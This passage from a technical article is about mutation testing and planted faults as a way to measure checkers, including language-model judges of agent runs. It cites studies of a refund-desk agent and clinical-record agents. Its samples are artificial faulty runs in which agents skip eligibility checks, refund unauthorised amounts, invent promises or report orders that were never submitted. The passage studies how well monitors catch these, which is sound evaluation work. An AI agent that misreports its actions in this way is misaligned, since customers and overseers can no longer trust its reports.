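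Several judges may do better than one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used planted faults to strengthen the tests in a benchmark of software repairs. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each mutant did the same thing as the reference solution. If the tests accepted a mutant that the judges considered wrong, the system wrote stricter tests. If the tests rejected a mutant that the judges considered equivalent, the system loosened them, so a mistaken vote could weaken a correct test.

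The safest way to confirm that a change is a fault is to run the mutant and see it fail. Some researchers keep only the mutants that fail. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), for example, describes removing every mutant that gave the same output as the original on the available tests, because there were too many to inspect by hand. This removes all the equivalent mutants, but also every real fault that the tests miss.

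Discarding every planted change that existing tests miss can remove many real faults along with the harmless changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, sampled 1,437 mutants from 15 rule-based and model-based generators. Existing tests caught 860 of them. Two of the researchers inspected the other 577 and found that 60 were equivalent to the original code. Discarding all 577 would have removed 517 real faults and left only the ones that were easier to catch. A benchmark built that way would contain only real faults, but it would overstate how well checkers do.

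How much equivalent mutants matter depends on why the faults are planted. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that plants privacy bugs in Meta's apps and then writes tests to catch them. The system keeps a new test only if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. No test can do that for an equivalent mutant, which behaves just like the original, so equivalents waste some computing time but never affect the tests that engineers receive. Foster and colleagues therefore call the problem "relatively unimportant" for their use. They still measured how well their model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, recognised equivalents. When it called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalents. With simple preprocessing, these figures rose to 95% and 96%, presumably because an ordinary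 program could recognise many of the equivalents.

### Documents, plans and designs

A report has no compiled form to compare and can't be run to see whether it fails, so the only way to tell whether a change is a fault is to judge it against the requirements, which are often vague. A task might ask for "a clear summary of the main findings" without saying which findings are the main ones. If an experimenter deletes the third most important finding, experts may disagree about whether that is a serious omission or good editing.

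A deletion may also be harmless because the document repeats the information elsewhere. For example, a sentence about missing data may appear in the methods section, under a table and in the conclusion. To be sure that a deletion is a fault, the experimenter has to read the rest of the document and check that nothing else in it makes the same point, even in different words.

A change to a plan can be harmless or serious, depending on how the steps rely on one another. Suppose the steps are to back up a database, warn its users, install an update and test it. Swapping the first two steps does no harm, but moving the backup to after the installation is a serious fault, even though the new plan reads just as smoothly. Deleting the warning is a fault only if anyone will be using the database at the time, and the plan may not include that information.

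Whether a change to a design is a fault often depends on what the system is for, which the task may not specify. Removing the backup server from a diagram is a fault if the service has to keep running when a server fails, but the simpler design may be better if the service only shows an office lunch menu. An experimenter can remove the ambiguity by adding explicit requirements to the task, but this makes the task less like the vague requests people actually make and gives the checker a hint about what to look for.

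The remaining option is expert judgement, but experts disagree. Even for code, the two researchers who labelled Wang and colleagues' mutants agreed well (a kappa of 0.8) but had to settle the rest by discussion. Nguyen and colleagues checked errors planted in research papers by hand and were also left in doubt about some of them.

An experimenter can calculate how much ambiguous cases could change a checker's score, which is better than forcing them into one category or the other. Suppose a checker flags 28 of 40 planted errors, a raw score of 70%, and 7 of the 40 are doubtful in the way that Nguyen and colleagues' were. If the checker missed all 7, it caught 28 of the other 33, or 85%. If it flagged all 7, it caught 21 of the other 33, or 64%. Once someone has identified the doubtful cases, a recount without them gives the exact score. Experimenters who have checked only a sample of a benchmark's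 faults can report only a range, and they can't confidently rank two checkers whose scores differ by less than the width of that range.

### When the original is already faulty

A supposedly clean parent also sometimes contains a real defect, and the benchmark records a false alarm if a checker finds it. Suppose 10 of 100 supposedly clean parents have a defect that nobody knows about. A checker that finds 9 of them and wrongly flags nothing else will appear to have a false alarm rate of 9%, while a checker that never reads the parents will appear to have a rate of 0%. Some of the apparent false alarms in Farrag's study of code reviewers arose this way.

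A defect in the original usually carries over into the mutant, where it causes a different error. A checker that notices only the old defect still flags the mutant and gets credit for catching the planted fault. This inflates both its catch rate and its false alarm rate.

Occasionally a change repairs the original, and software engineers use this to fix and locate bugs. *Practical Program Repair via Bytecode Mutation* (2018) describes a tool that makes simple one-statement changes to buggy Java programs, much like those made by ordinary mutation operators, in the hope that one will fix the bug. In one example it tried 1,289 changes and found 2 plausible fixes. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang and colleagues use a method of locating bugs called MUSE. It mutates a faulty program in many places and looks for mutants that make failing tests pass, since a change that helps is probably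 close to the bug.

Small random changes to code probably seldom repair anything, given the rate of two in 1,289. Deletions from prose are more likely to, because AI-written reports often contain claims that should be removed. Suppose the original bicycle report had said that a new cycle lane caused the rise in Harbour, with no evidence in the file, and the experimenter deleted that sentence to plant an omission. A good checker would flag the original and pass the mutant, and the benchmark would mark it wrong both times. A measure that subtracts flags on originals from flags on mutants would score this pair −1, the worst possible result.

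Starting from better originals helps, but peer review and passing tests are weak evidence of quality. Peer reviewers miss errors, and Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about one in five of the repairs that a benchmark's original tests had accepted. A practical approach is to inspect whatever the checkers flag in the unmodified originals, because those flags are the most likely to reveal an unknown defect. This still misses any defect that no checker flagged. Inspecting flags from only some of the checkers being compared would also bias the corrections in favour of those checkers.

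### Are harmless changes too rare to matter?

Some researchers leave equivalent mutants in the count because they consider them rare. Wang and colleagues call the share of such mutants "typically negligible in practice", citing their own earlier study among others. That earlier study, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, partly supports the claim. Equivalent mutants made up 1% and 2% of those produced by two rule-based tools for Java, but between 3% and 11% of those produced by generators built on large language models. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 mutants, so small differences between generators mean little. Kushigian and colleagues' larger study found a median of 3% across seven Java projects, ranging from 2% to 5%.

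If 3% of the changes are harmless, the formula above limits the distortion to 3 points. That hardly matters when comparing a checker that catches 60% of the faults with one that catches 80%, but it matters a great deal for a checker that catches nearly everything. Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes are harmless and a checker catches 97% of the other 970. It misses 29 real faults and correctly passes the 30 harmless changes, which then make up about half of its 59 recorded misses. Something similar happened in an audit of hardware reviews, where six mislabelled pairs made up half of all the misses. The share of harmless changes therefore has to be small compared with the checker's miss rate, and miss rates are falling as models improve.

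Keeping only the faults that are hard to detect raises the share of harmless changes in the set. In an example from Kushigian and colleagues, 5% of the mutants are equivalent, meaning that they don't change the program's behavior, and a test suite kills 80% of all the mutants. The survivors are then 25% equivalent. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' samples of surviving mutants, the equivalent share was 3 to 4% for rule-based tools and 10 to 17% for generators built on large language models. Benchmark designers who discard every fault that a model can find similarly remove many real faults and few harmless changes, so the remaining set needs more checking than the original.

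The rate also varies with the program and how the faults are made. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) reports that about 40% of one small program's mutants were equivalent. At Meta, a quarter of the model-written mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were trivially identical to the original, and Foster and colleagues' system classified only 51% as real changes. In documents, 7% of the planted errors were doubtful in Xi and colleagues' hand-checked sample and 18% in Nguyen and colleagues', even though both teams had already filtered their errors.

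So the claim holds for rule-made changes to ordinary Java projects, as long as the checker misses far more than a few percent of the faults and nobody has selected the mutants for difficulty. It may hold for model-written bugs after careful filtering. There is little reason to believe it for reports, plans and designs, and an experimenter who wants to compare good checkers will have to review the misses by hand.

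## When a set of planted faults is good enough

Even after an experimenter removes every harmless change, the remaining faults may make a poor test because they are all of one kind or so easy that every checker finds them. Software testers call a test suite mutation-adequate for a set of mutants if it catches all of them except the equivalent ones, which gives it a mutation score of 1. Jia and Harman describe a score of 1 as the method's goal. But adequacy depends on which mutants the tester chose. In the delivery-charge example, the tests on orders of 80 and 20 euros would have been adequate for a set without the `>` mutant, but would still have missed a bug that affects only orders of exactly 50 euros.

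Testers can't plant every possible fault, so they plant small ones and rely on two assumptions that DeMillo and colleagues introduced in 1978. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real bugs resemble small changes. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch all the simple faults also catch most of the complex ones.

### Do competent authors make small mistakes?

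Early studies disagree about how many bugs are simple. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies of single projects, one of which classed about 20% of bugs as simple and the other about 85%. A later study of more than 4,000 projects found that most bugs differed from the corrected code by much more than a typical mutant differs from the original code. However, it took its bugs from issue trackers, where about 40% of the entries labelled as bugs are really requests for improvements or other changes.

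Stein and colleagues took 397 confirmed bugs from five Java projects and had a program search for a chain of mutations that would turn the corrected code back into the buggy code. The bugs affected 471 files. With 11 standard mutation operators, the program reproduced 14 of the files exactly. With five more operators, such as deleting any method call or replacing one name with another, it reproduced 27 exactly and most of the others in part. It failed mainly when the buggy version contained a method call or a conditional block that the corrected version lacked. There are practically endless calls that a general insertion rule could add.

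Stein and colleagues extrapolated from the partial chains and estimated that four or fewer mutations would reproduce 40% of the bugs and that twenty or fewer would reproduce 80%. They consider this support for the assumption, though they acknowledge that a strict reading would support the opposite conclusion. Twenty changes are hard to call a small mistake, so the result better supports the weaker claim that many bugs amount to a handful of small changes.

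For work by language models, the assumption is plausible for some errors but not others. In Luo and colleagues' example, the agent that wrote the start-up script got a few lines wrong in an otherwise sound program. But an agent that misunderstands its task may write a clean program that solves a different problem, and no short series of edits would correct it.

A small mistake can also change much of the artifact. Suppose the agent that wrote the bicycle report had filtered the file for June instead of May. Every figure for the month could be wrong, and the figures would all agree with one another. Changing a single number in the finished report doesn't reproduce this kind of error. It would be more realistic to change the filter and let the agent write the report from the result.

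### The coupling effect

The evidence for the coupling effect in programs is stronger. Jia and Harman describe experiments on a few small programs, in which tests that caught the single-change mutants also caught over 99% of mutants that combined two or three changes.

In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce explain why one fault seldom hides another. Suppose a program passes its input through two functions in turn, both faulty, and the first passes a wrong value to the second. The second fault hides the first only if the second function turns that wrong value into the right output. If the second function has *m* possible inputs and *n* possible outputs, there are *nᵐ* possible versions of it, and *nᵐ⁻¹* of them give the right output for that wrong value. If all versions are equally likely, the chance that the second fault hides the first is therefore 1/*n*. That is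 one in a thousand for a function with 1,000 possible outputs, but one in two for a function that returns only yes or no.

Real faulty versions aren't equally likely, so Gopinath and colleagues also reversed past changes in 25 Java projects, one at a time and in pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that failed with either change reversed alone also failed with both reversed. In one large project they reversed up to 64 changes together, and the figure was still about 99%.

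The theory doesn't cover faults that are too intertwined to separate. For example, the Python line `x, y = y, x` swaps two values. Changing the first name on the right gives both variables the old value of `x`, and changing the second gives both the old value of `y`. Making both changes leaves the variables as they were. A test that checks only whether their sum is unchanged would usually catch either change alone but never the two together.

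Some real faults also have no simple planted counterpart. A study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), concludes that mutants could have helped prevent 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs. It adds that mutation testing can help check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

The coupling effect doesn't obviously depend on who wrote the program, so it may hold about as well for model-written code. But it does depend on the checker being a test suite, whose tests fail automatically when faulty code gives them a wrong result. A language model reading a document has to notice the fault, and noticing one kind doesn't guarantee noticing another. For example, the GPT-4o system that reviewed climate-policy studies was much worse at catching deletions than flaws written into the text. So an experimenter who wants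 to know how well a model catches deletions has to plant deletions.

### Redundant mutants

Adding more faults doesn't necessarily improve a set, because many of them may test the same thing. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) defines subsumption between mutants (planted faults) for any collection of tests. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one test catches A and every test that catches A also catches B, which makes B redundant in a set that already contains A.

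In the delivery program, the `>` mutant gives a wrong charge only for an order of exactly 50, while the `<` mutant does so for every order, so any test that catches `>` also catches `<`. Without the redundant `<` mutant, the tests on 80 and 20 euros would have caught one of two mutants, for a score of 0.5 instead of 0.67. *Cerebro* (2021) calls a score that leaves out redundant mutants a "subsuming mutation score", and warns that including them can make a testing technique look better than it is.

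The more easy faults a set contains, the more they inflate scores and make checkers look alike. Suppose 70 of 100 planted faults are so easy that any reader would catch them. Two checkers catch all 70 and score 85 and 91 overall. Of the 30 harder faults, they caught 15 and 21, or 50% and 70%. Removing the easy faults widens the gap in scores, but it adds no evidence that one checker is better, because the two still differ by six catches.

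If many of the harder planted faults are of the same kind, the worse checker can score higher. For example, if 20 of 30 harder faults are flipped signs in equations, a checker that catches only flipped signs will outscore one that catches everything else.

Faults planted on the same line of code are often redundant. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Google's engineers generated many planted faults, called mutants, on the lines that bug fixes had changed. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests caught either all of them or none.

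Redundant mutants have also misled researchers about which mutants they need. Jia and Harman describe a study in which just five of 22 mutation operators were enough to achieve a score of 99.5%, so the other 17 seemed almost unnecessary. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), later researchers found that such shortcuts work well when judged against the full set of mutants, but not when the redundant ones are removed.

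No procedure can identify every redundant mutant, because that would require knowing how each one behaves on every possible input. Researchers instead compare mutants on the tests they have. An experimenter could similarly compare which models catch which planted faults, but this takes many models. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) shows that the largest number of mutants that can remain after removing redundant ones is the number of ways to choose half of the tests, rounding half down if the number of tests is odd. With four models in place of tests, at most six faults could remain, however many the experimenter planted. Many of the others would look redundant only because too few models had tried them. The comparison is also less reliable because a model may catch a fault in one run and miss it in the next.

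Removing redundant mutants can also discard useful information. *Assertion Inferring Mutants* (2023) describes using mutants to infer assertions, conditions that should hold whenever a program reaches a given point. Keeping only the non-redundant mutants lost almost half the assertions. It is safer to keep every fault and report a separate score for the harder ones.

### Faults that never reach the reader

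A checker can also miss a fault because nothing it reads reveals the problem. As with equivalent mutants, the faulty code may never run, may leave the program's state unchanged, or may change it without affecting the output. The original form of mutation testing, now called strong mutation, counts a mutant as caught only if the final output differs. In 1982 Howden proposed weak mutation, which requires only that the result differ right after the changed part runs. As Jia and Harman explain, this saves running the whole program for every mutant, but the resulting tests can be less effective. A later step may remove the difference before it reaches the output.

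Suppose the agent that wrote the bicycle report also produced a script that counts the trips and a table of exact counts, which the report rounds to the nearest hundred. An experimenter changes the script so that it double-counts every trip that crosses midnight. If no trips crossed midnight, the results stay the same. If nine trips in South did, the table shows 3,421 trips there instead of 3,412, but the report still says 3,400. The fault then counts as exposed under weak mutation, because the script's count changed, but not under strong mutation applied to the report.

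A checker that reads only the report can't catch this fault. If the user asked only for the report, the mutant is equivalent, because the report is still correct. If the user also asked for the table, the fault is real. The miss should then count against an agent that had the table and didn't open it, because deciding what to inspect is part of self-verification, but not against a reviewer who received only the report. The experimenter should record where each fault becomes visible and give a separate catch rate for faults that were visible in what the checker read.

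The same distinctions apply to faults injected during a run. In some of Kaynar and colleagues' partial-data runs, the fault never occurred or left the data unchanged, so it couldn't have affected the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues similarly classify mutants that survive a test suite by whether the tests ran the changed code and whether the change altered the program's state. They found that models using their prompt were more likely than other generators to put mutants in code the tests never ran.

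### An adequacy theorem for agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends mutation adequacy to agents, but the experimenter changes the agent to grade the developer's tests, rather than changing an artifact to grade the agent.

An agent in this scheme consists of a prompt, tools, a language model and the logic that controls the steps. Twelve mutation operators alter the prompt, the tools, the model or the context the agent receives, for example by dropping an instruction, removing a tool, substituting an older model or cutting the input short. Because an agent behaves differently from run to run, the tests have to run both the original and the mutant many times. They catch the mutant if the overall verdict changes, the pass rate changes by a large and statistically significant amount, or the pattern of outputs or steps changes significantly. The agent mutation score is the number of mutants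 caught divided by the number that aren't equivalent to the original.

This score is hard to interpret because of how Bhardwaj defines equivalence. A mutant is equivalent only if its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the original's. One operator replaces "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document", which might change the wording of the answers without making them worse. A harmless change of wording therefore counts as a fault, and tests that flag it score higher.

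The adequacy theorem concerns regressions, which are later changes that make the agent worse. Let τ (tau) be the tests' mutation score, δ (delta) the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ the average effect of one mutation. The theorem states that

probability of detecting the regression ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)).

For a mutation score of 0.8 and a regression with twice the effect of an average mutation, the guaranteed probability is 0.69. It approaches 0.8 as regressions get larger.

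The proof assumes a form of the coupling effect in which any regression is a combination of simple mutations, and the tests miss it only if they would miss every one of those mutations. It also assumes that the tests miss each mutation with probability at most 1 − τ, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the chance that the tests miss a regression shrinks exponentially with the number of mutations in it.

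The theorem's result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. If a regression contains even one such mutation, the tests catch that mutation, and therefore the regression, with a probability of at least τ. This guarantee is stronger than the theorem's and doesn't require independence. But it holds only if the mutations that make up real regressions are as easy to catch as the planted ones, which is what a developer would want to find out.

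Bhardwaj acknowledges that the coupling effect lacks large-scale validation for changes to agents. The experiments don't test the theorem either. The agents' pass rate stayed at 100% in the comparison of detection methods, and experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. Even if the theorem held, a high score would show only that the tests detect changes to the agent, not whether the agent notices errors in its own work.

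### Choosing the faults and reporting the results

Without a useful guarantee, experimenters must rely on practical criteria. A sensible start is to list the kinds of fault that matter for the task and plant several of each. Litvak drew 100 planted errors from a list of 62 kinds. If the errors covered the whole list, there were fewer than two per kind on average, too few to show how well a checker catches any one kind. Language models can help add variety. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' study, the most varied model-written mutants introduced 49 new types of code element, compared with 2 for those from Major, a rule-based tool.

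Experimenters should also report a score for each kind of fault, because the average depends on the mix. Suppose a checker catches 90% of altered numbers and 30% of deletions. It scores 78% overall if four in five of the faults are altered numbers, but 60% if half are. The mix can be very uneven when each rule for planting faults is applied wherever it fits. Jia and Harman report that two of the 22 rules in an early mutation testing tool produced about 30 to 40% of all its altered programs.

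The set should be hard enough that even the best checker misses a fair number of faults. The first version of Litvak's benchmark was too easy. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), which used single-edit faults in short Python programs, describes leading models as being at an "accuracy ceiling" in locating faults. If three checkers catch 98, 99 and 100 of 100 faults, the differences between them may be due to luck or labelling errors. A few easy faults are still useful for confirming that a checker works at all, as long as they don't count towards the main score. Keeping only the faults that one model missed would make the set unfairly hard for that model.

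Finally, the faults should come from many different parents. A model that misunderstands a paper will probably miss several of the errors planted in it, so those errors don't provide independent evidence. Let *N* be the total number of faults and *m* the number per parent. Let ρ (rho) measure how similar the results are within a parent, from 0 (no more similar than across parents) to 1 (the checker catches all of a parent's faults or none). The faults are then worth about

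*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones.

Litvak's 100 errors came from ten papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 62 to 80%. If results for errors in the same paper had a correlation ρ of 0.2, which is only a guess, the 100 errors would give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 56 to 86%. The 610 faults in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* came from 144 programs, so at the same ρ they would be equivalent to about 370 independent ones.

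Planting more faults in the same parents soon stops helping. With ten papers and a ρ of 0.2, even an unlimited number of errors would give no more information than 50 independent ones. Xi and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping one error per paper. An experimenter who plants several can estimate the confidence interval by repeatedly sampling whole parents at random with replacement, keeping all the faults in each, and recalculating the score each time. To compare two checkers, the experimenter should use the same samples for both and calculate the difference between their scores in each.

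## Scoring catches together with false alarms

Even a well-chosen set of faults gives a misleading score if the experimenter counts only the catches. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had language models review answers that each cited one internet standard. An answer was wrong if a newer standard had replaced the cited one by the date in the question. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, a small open model, caught 42 of 48 wrong answers (88%), a share similar to that of leading commercial models. But it also flagged 43 of those 48 answers when the question gave an earlier date, when the cited standards were still in force and the answers were correct. The model flagged old citations regardless of the date, which its catch rate alone could not show.

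### Paired discrimination

The remedy is to show the checker both versions of each artifact, one at a time, and subtract. Let a flag count as 1 and a pass as 0. Paired discrimination is the average, over all planted faults, of

verdict on the mutant − verdict on its clean parent.

Paired discrimination is the average score across pairs, where a pair scores 1 if the checker flags only the mutant, −1 if it flags only the parent, and 0 if it flags both or neither. Suppose a checker sees ten pairs and flags both versions in four, only the mutant in five, and only the parent in one. Its paired discrimination is (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4, which equals its 90% catch rate minus its 50% flag rate on the parents. A perfect checker scores 1. A checker that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0 on average.

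Paired discrimination is therefore the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, as long as the false alarm rate comes from the same parents and counts each parent once for every fault planted in it. A false alarm rate from other correct work can give a very different result, because a checker may flag correct work more often on some kinds of task than on others.

Experimenters should report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate as well as the difference between them, because two checkers can have the same difference but very different rates. A checker that catches 60% of faults and flags 10% of correct work scores 0.5, and so does one that catches 90% and flags 40%, but the second raises four times as many false alarms.

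### A support desk with planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied this measure to the records of an agent that handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check eligibility. It then has to refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if no refund is due, and send a reply that states only what the records support. The refund tool doesn't enforce this procedure and pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, so an agent can skip a step and still reach the right outcome.

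Mohammadi used a fixed script as the agent, and it followed the procedure correctly in 100 clean runs. A program planted each fault by changing one step of the script and rerunning it, so the tools' responses were genuine. There were six kinds of fault with 50 runs each, which brought the total to 400 labelled runs.

Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, checked every run in two ways. As a reply checker, it received only the request and the agent's final reply, and judged whether the reply resolved the case. As a step checker, it received the whole run and instructions to check each step.

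| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply checker: catch rate | Reply checker: paired discrimination | Step checker: catch rate | Step checker: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
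| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply checker could not detect the first four kinds of fault, because the reply was identical to the one in the clean run. It was still credited with catching 34–76% of them, because it would have flagged those replies anyway. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two faults that can occur only when a refund is due had the highest catch rates. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the four catch rates fell to 20–26%, and the paired discrimination was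 still zero.

This case also shows why the parents have to match. The reply checker flagged 109 of the 200 faulty runs with unchanged replies, or about 55%, and 33 of the 100 clean runs. Subtracting one overall rate from the other would make the checker appear to discriminate by more than 20 points on faults it couldn't detect. The gap arises only because the faulty runs included more refunds than the clean runs.

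The step checker caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. In 75 of the faulty runs it had an extra clue, because the reply still stated the authorised amount although the agent had refunded the full price. The step checker also differed from the reply checker in both what it saw and what it had to do. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations of input and task, and measured paired discrimination on the faults that left the reply unchanged.

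| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees only the reply** | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| **Sees every step** | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The model needed to see the steps to catch the errors, and the instruction to check each step helped it catch more of them. Without that instruction, it still flagged every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, perhaps because those mistakes did not harm the customer.

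The step checker missed most of the invented promises in replies. Each promise was one of four sentences that the program added to the end of a correct reply. The checker caught the one about a 10-euro voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in a combined 42 runs. In one run, the reply included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The checker went through all six steps and returned a verdict that the agent had followed the procedure, with a confidence of 0.92. The 18% catch rate mostly reflects how often the voucher sentence came up, so it is a poor estimate of how the checker would do on other invented promises.

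A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step. Its catch rate was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was still high at 0.85. A checker that flagged every run would have scored about the same, because three quarters of the runs were faulty. Although the model's flags didn't help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones, it named the correct faulty step in 222 of its 297 catches, so its answers were still useful for locating faults.

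### How many flags are right

Real sets of work rarely have faults in three-quarters of their items. Suppose 5% of a support desk's cases contain a fault, and the reply checker has the same overall catch rate (61%) and false alarm rate (33%) as in the study. In 1,000 cases, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| **Correct** | 314 | 636 | 950 |

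Only 31 of the 345 flags (9%) are right, so a person who investigated every flag would look at about eleven cases for each fault found. A pass is also weak evidence that a case has no fault, since 5% of cases were faulty before the check and 3% of those that pass still are.

The general formula uses the catch rate *c*, the false alarm rate *f* and the share of artifacts that are faulty, *p*:

share of flags that are right = *p* × *c* ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

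In the study itself, where *p* was 75%, the reply checker's flags were right 85% of the time. In Luo and colleagues' study, 68% of the first solutions were wrong, so a checker with the same catch and false-alarm rates would be right about 80% of the time when it flagged one. The share of correct flags on a benchmark therefore mostly reflects how many faults the benchmark contains.

When faults are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the catch rate, and measuring it takes many clean runs. The step checker raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but a true rate as high as 3.6% is compatible with that result. If the rate were 3.6% and 5% of cases had faults, only 55% of the checker's flags would be right. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% would be right, Mohammadi would have needed more than 700 clean runs without a false alarm.

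A small increase in false alarms can also cancel out a gain in catches. Mohammadi applied the step checker three times to each run, with some randomness in its answers. Taking the majority verdict brought no measurable improvement. Flagging a run if any of the three answers flagged it raised the catch rate on invented promises from 16% to 36%, and the false alarm rate only from 1% to 2%. But with faults in 5% of cases, the share of flags that were right would fall from 82% to 70%.

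### Clinical orders, by kind and severity of fault

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used paired discrimination on runs by agents that work with electronic health records. The runs came mainly from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks in which agents look up patient data and place orders in a simulated record system. Ghafouri kept 193 clean runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked each step, then made 416 faulty copies of them with one planted fault each. Six open models checked every run under eight combinations of evidence and instructions.

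As at the support desk, the models' results depended most on the evidence they saw. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and showed no discrimination on faults that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's tool calls, their discrimination on those faults rose to almost 0.5, but they still flagged about 40% of the correct runs. When they saw what the record system had returned as well, their discrimination rose to 0.81 and their false alarm rate fell to 7%.

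With the full run, including the agent's reasoning, and an instruction to check each step, average catch rates varied widely by kind of fault.

| Planted fault | Number planted | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose or recorded value given in the wrong unit | 60 | 99% |
| Lookup or order for the wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
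| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 60 | 80% |
| Order placed or omitted against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% |
| Value from the record misreported | 60 | 49% |

The catch rate overstates how well the models recognised skipped laboratory checks. They caught 95% of these, but their paired discrimination was at most 0.74, so they must have flagged at least a fifth of the matching parents as well. Their false alarm rate over all the correct runs was only 6%, and subtracting that rate instead would have given a score of about 0.89.

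Misreported values were the hardest faults for the models to detect. Showing the models the agent's reasoning lowered their discrimination on these faults by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning sometimes repeats the wrong value as fact. The benchmark's grader caught all misreported values but none of the 38 skipped checks. A majority vote of the models, combined with the program that checked each step, caught 97% of all faults.

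Ghafouri also assigned each fault to one of four levels of potential harm, using fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed. Only 12 faults reached the top level, which covers permanent harm and death, and nine of them were tenfold overdoses. Discrimination was 0.16 higher on these 12 than on the rest. But most of the 12 were wrong doses, which models catch well anyway, so the difference doesn't show that models are better at catching errors because they are dangerous.

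The severity scores are more useful for comparing models. Five of the six models caught all 12 of the most dangerous faults. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine overdoses, although its overall discrimination of 0.73 was well within the range of the others. An average score alone would have hidden these serious misses. But 12 cases are too few to conclude much about severity, so experimenters who care about dangerous errors should plant more of them.

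Even the strongest model would produce many false warnings in ordinary use. Ghafouri calculated that 63% of the model's warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, and 25% if 1% were faulty.

### Harmless edits as a control

Even with pairing, a checker that reacts to signs of editing will appear to detect faults, because the experimenter has edited the mutant but not the parent. This could well happen in documents, since human raters thought a third of the contradictions Teo and colleagues planted didn't fit the surrounding sentences.

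The usual control is a harmless edit. Equivalent mutants distort the count if they go unnoticed, but they are useful as controls when made deliberately and labelled. If a checker flags a control more often than the original, it is reacting to the edit itself. Ghafouri made 60 such controls by reordering the fields in a lookup or an order, or by adding a trailing zero to a number. These edits changed the models' verdicts little, so superficial changes probably don't explain the results.

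However, the controls changed the runs much less than some of the faults did. Reordering two fields can't show how a checker reacts to a run with a step removed. For a written report, a better control would be to have the model that plants the faults rewrite the same passage at similar length without changing its meaning. The experimenter could then subtract the flag rate on these rewrites instead of the rate on the unedited originals.

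Shah and colleagues used a more demanding control, a correct answer that looks like a wrong one. Each of these decoys cited a standard that was still in force because a newer one had updated it without replacing it. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 replaced citations and flagged 8 of the 48 decoys. In every decoy it flagged, the two standards had nearly identical titles. It seems to have treated resemblance as evidence that one document had replaced the other. That is often reasonable for internet standards, but it might not work for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

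The decoys also revealed a drawback to an apparent improvement that counting only catches would have missed. In another test, the researchers gave the models a line from a record of replacements, after removing half of the entries. On the 24 replaced standards that the record now listed as in force, GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9. The record also reduced its false alarms on the decoys from 8 to 0. Warning the model that the record was incomplete brought its catches back to 23, but its false alarms also returned to 8.

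### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A checker can flag a faulty artifact for a problem it doesn't have. When Shah and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the citation without either document's text, it objected to all 24 wrong answers in the pilot. It said in only 11 cases that a newer standard had replaced the cited one.

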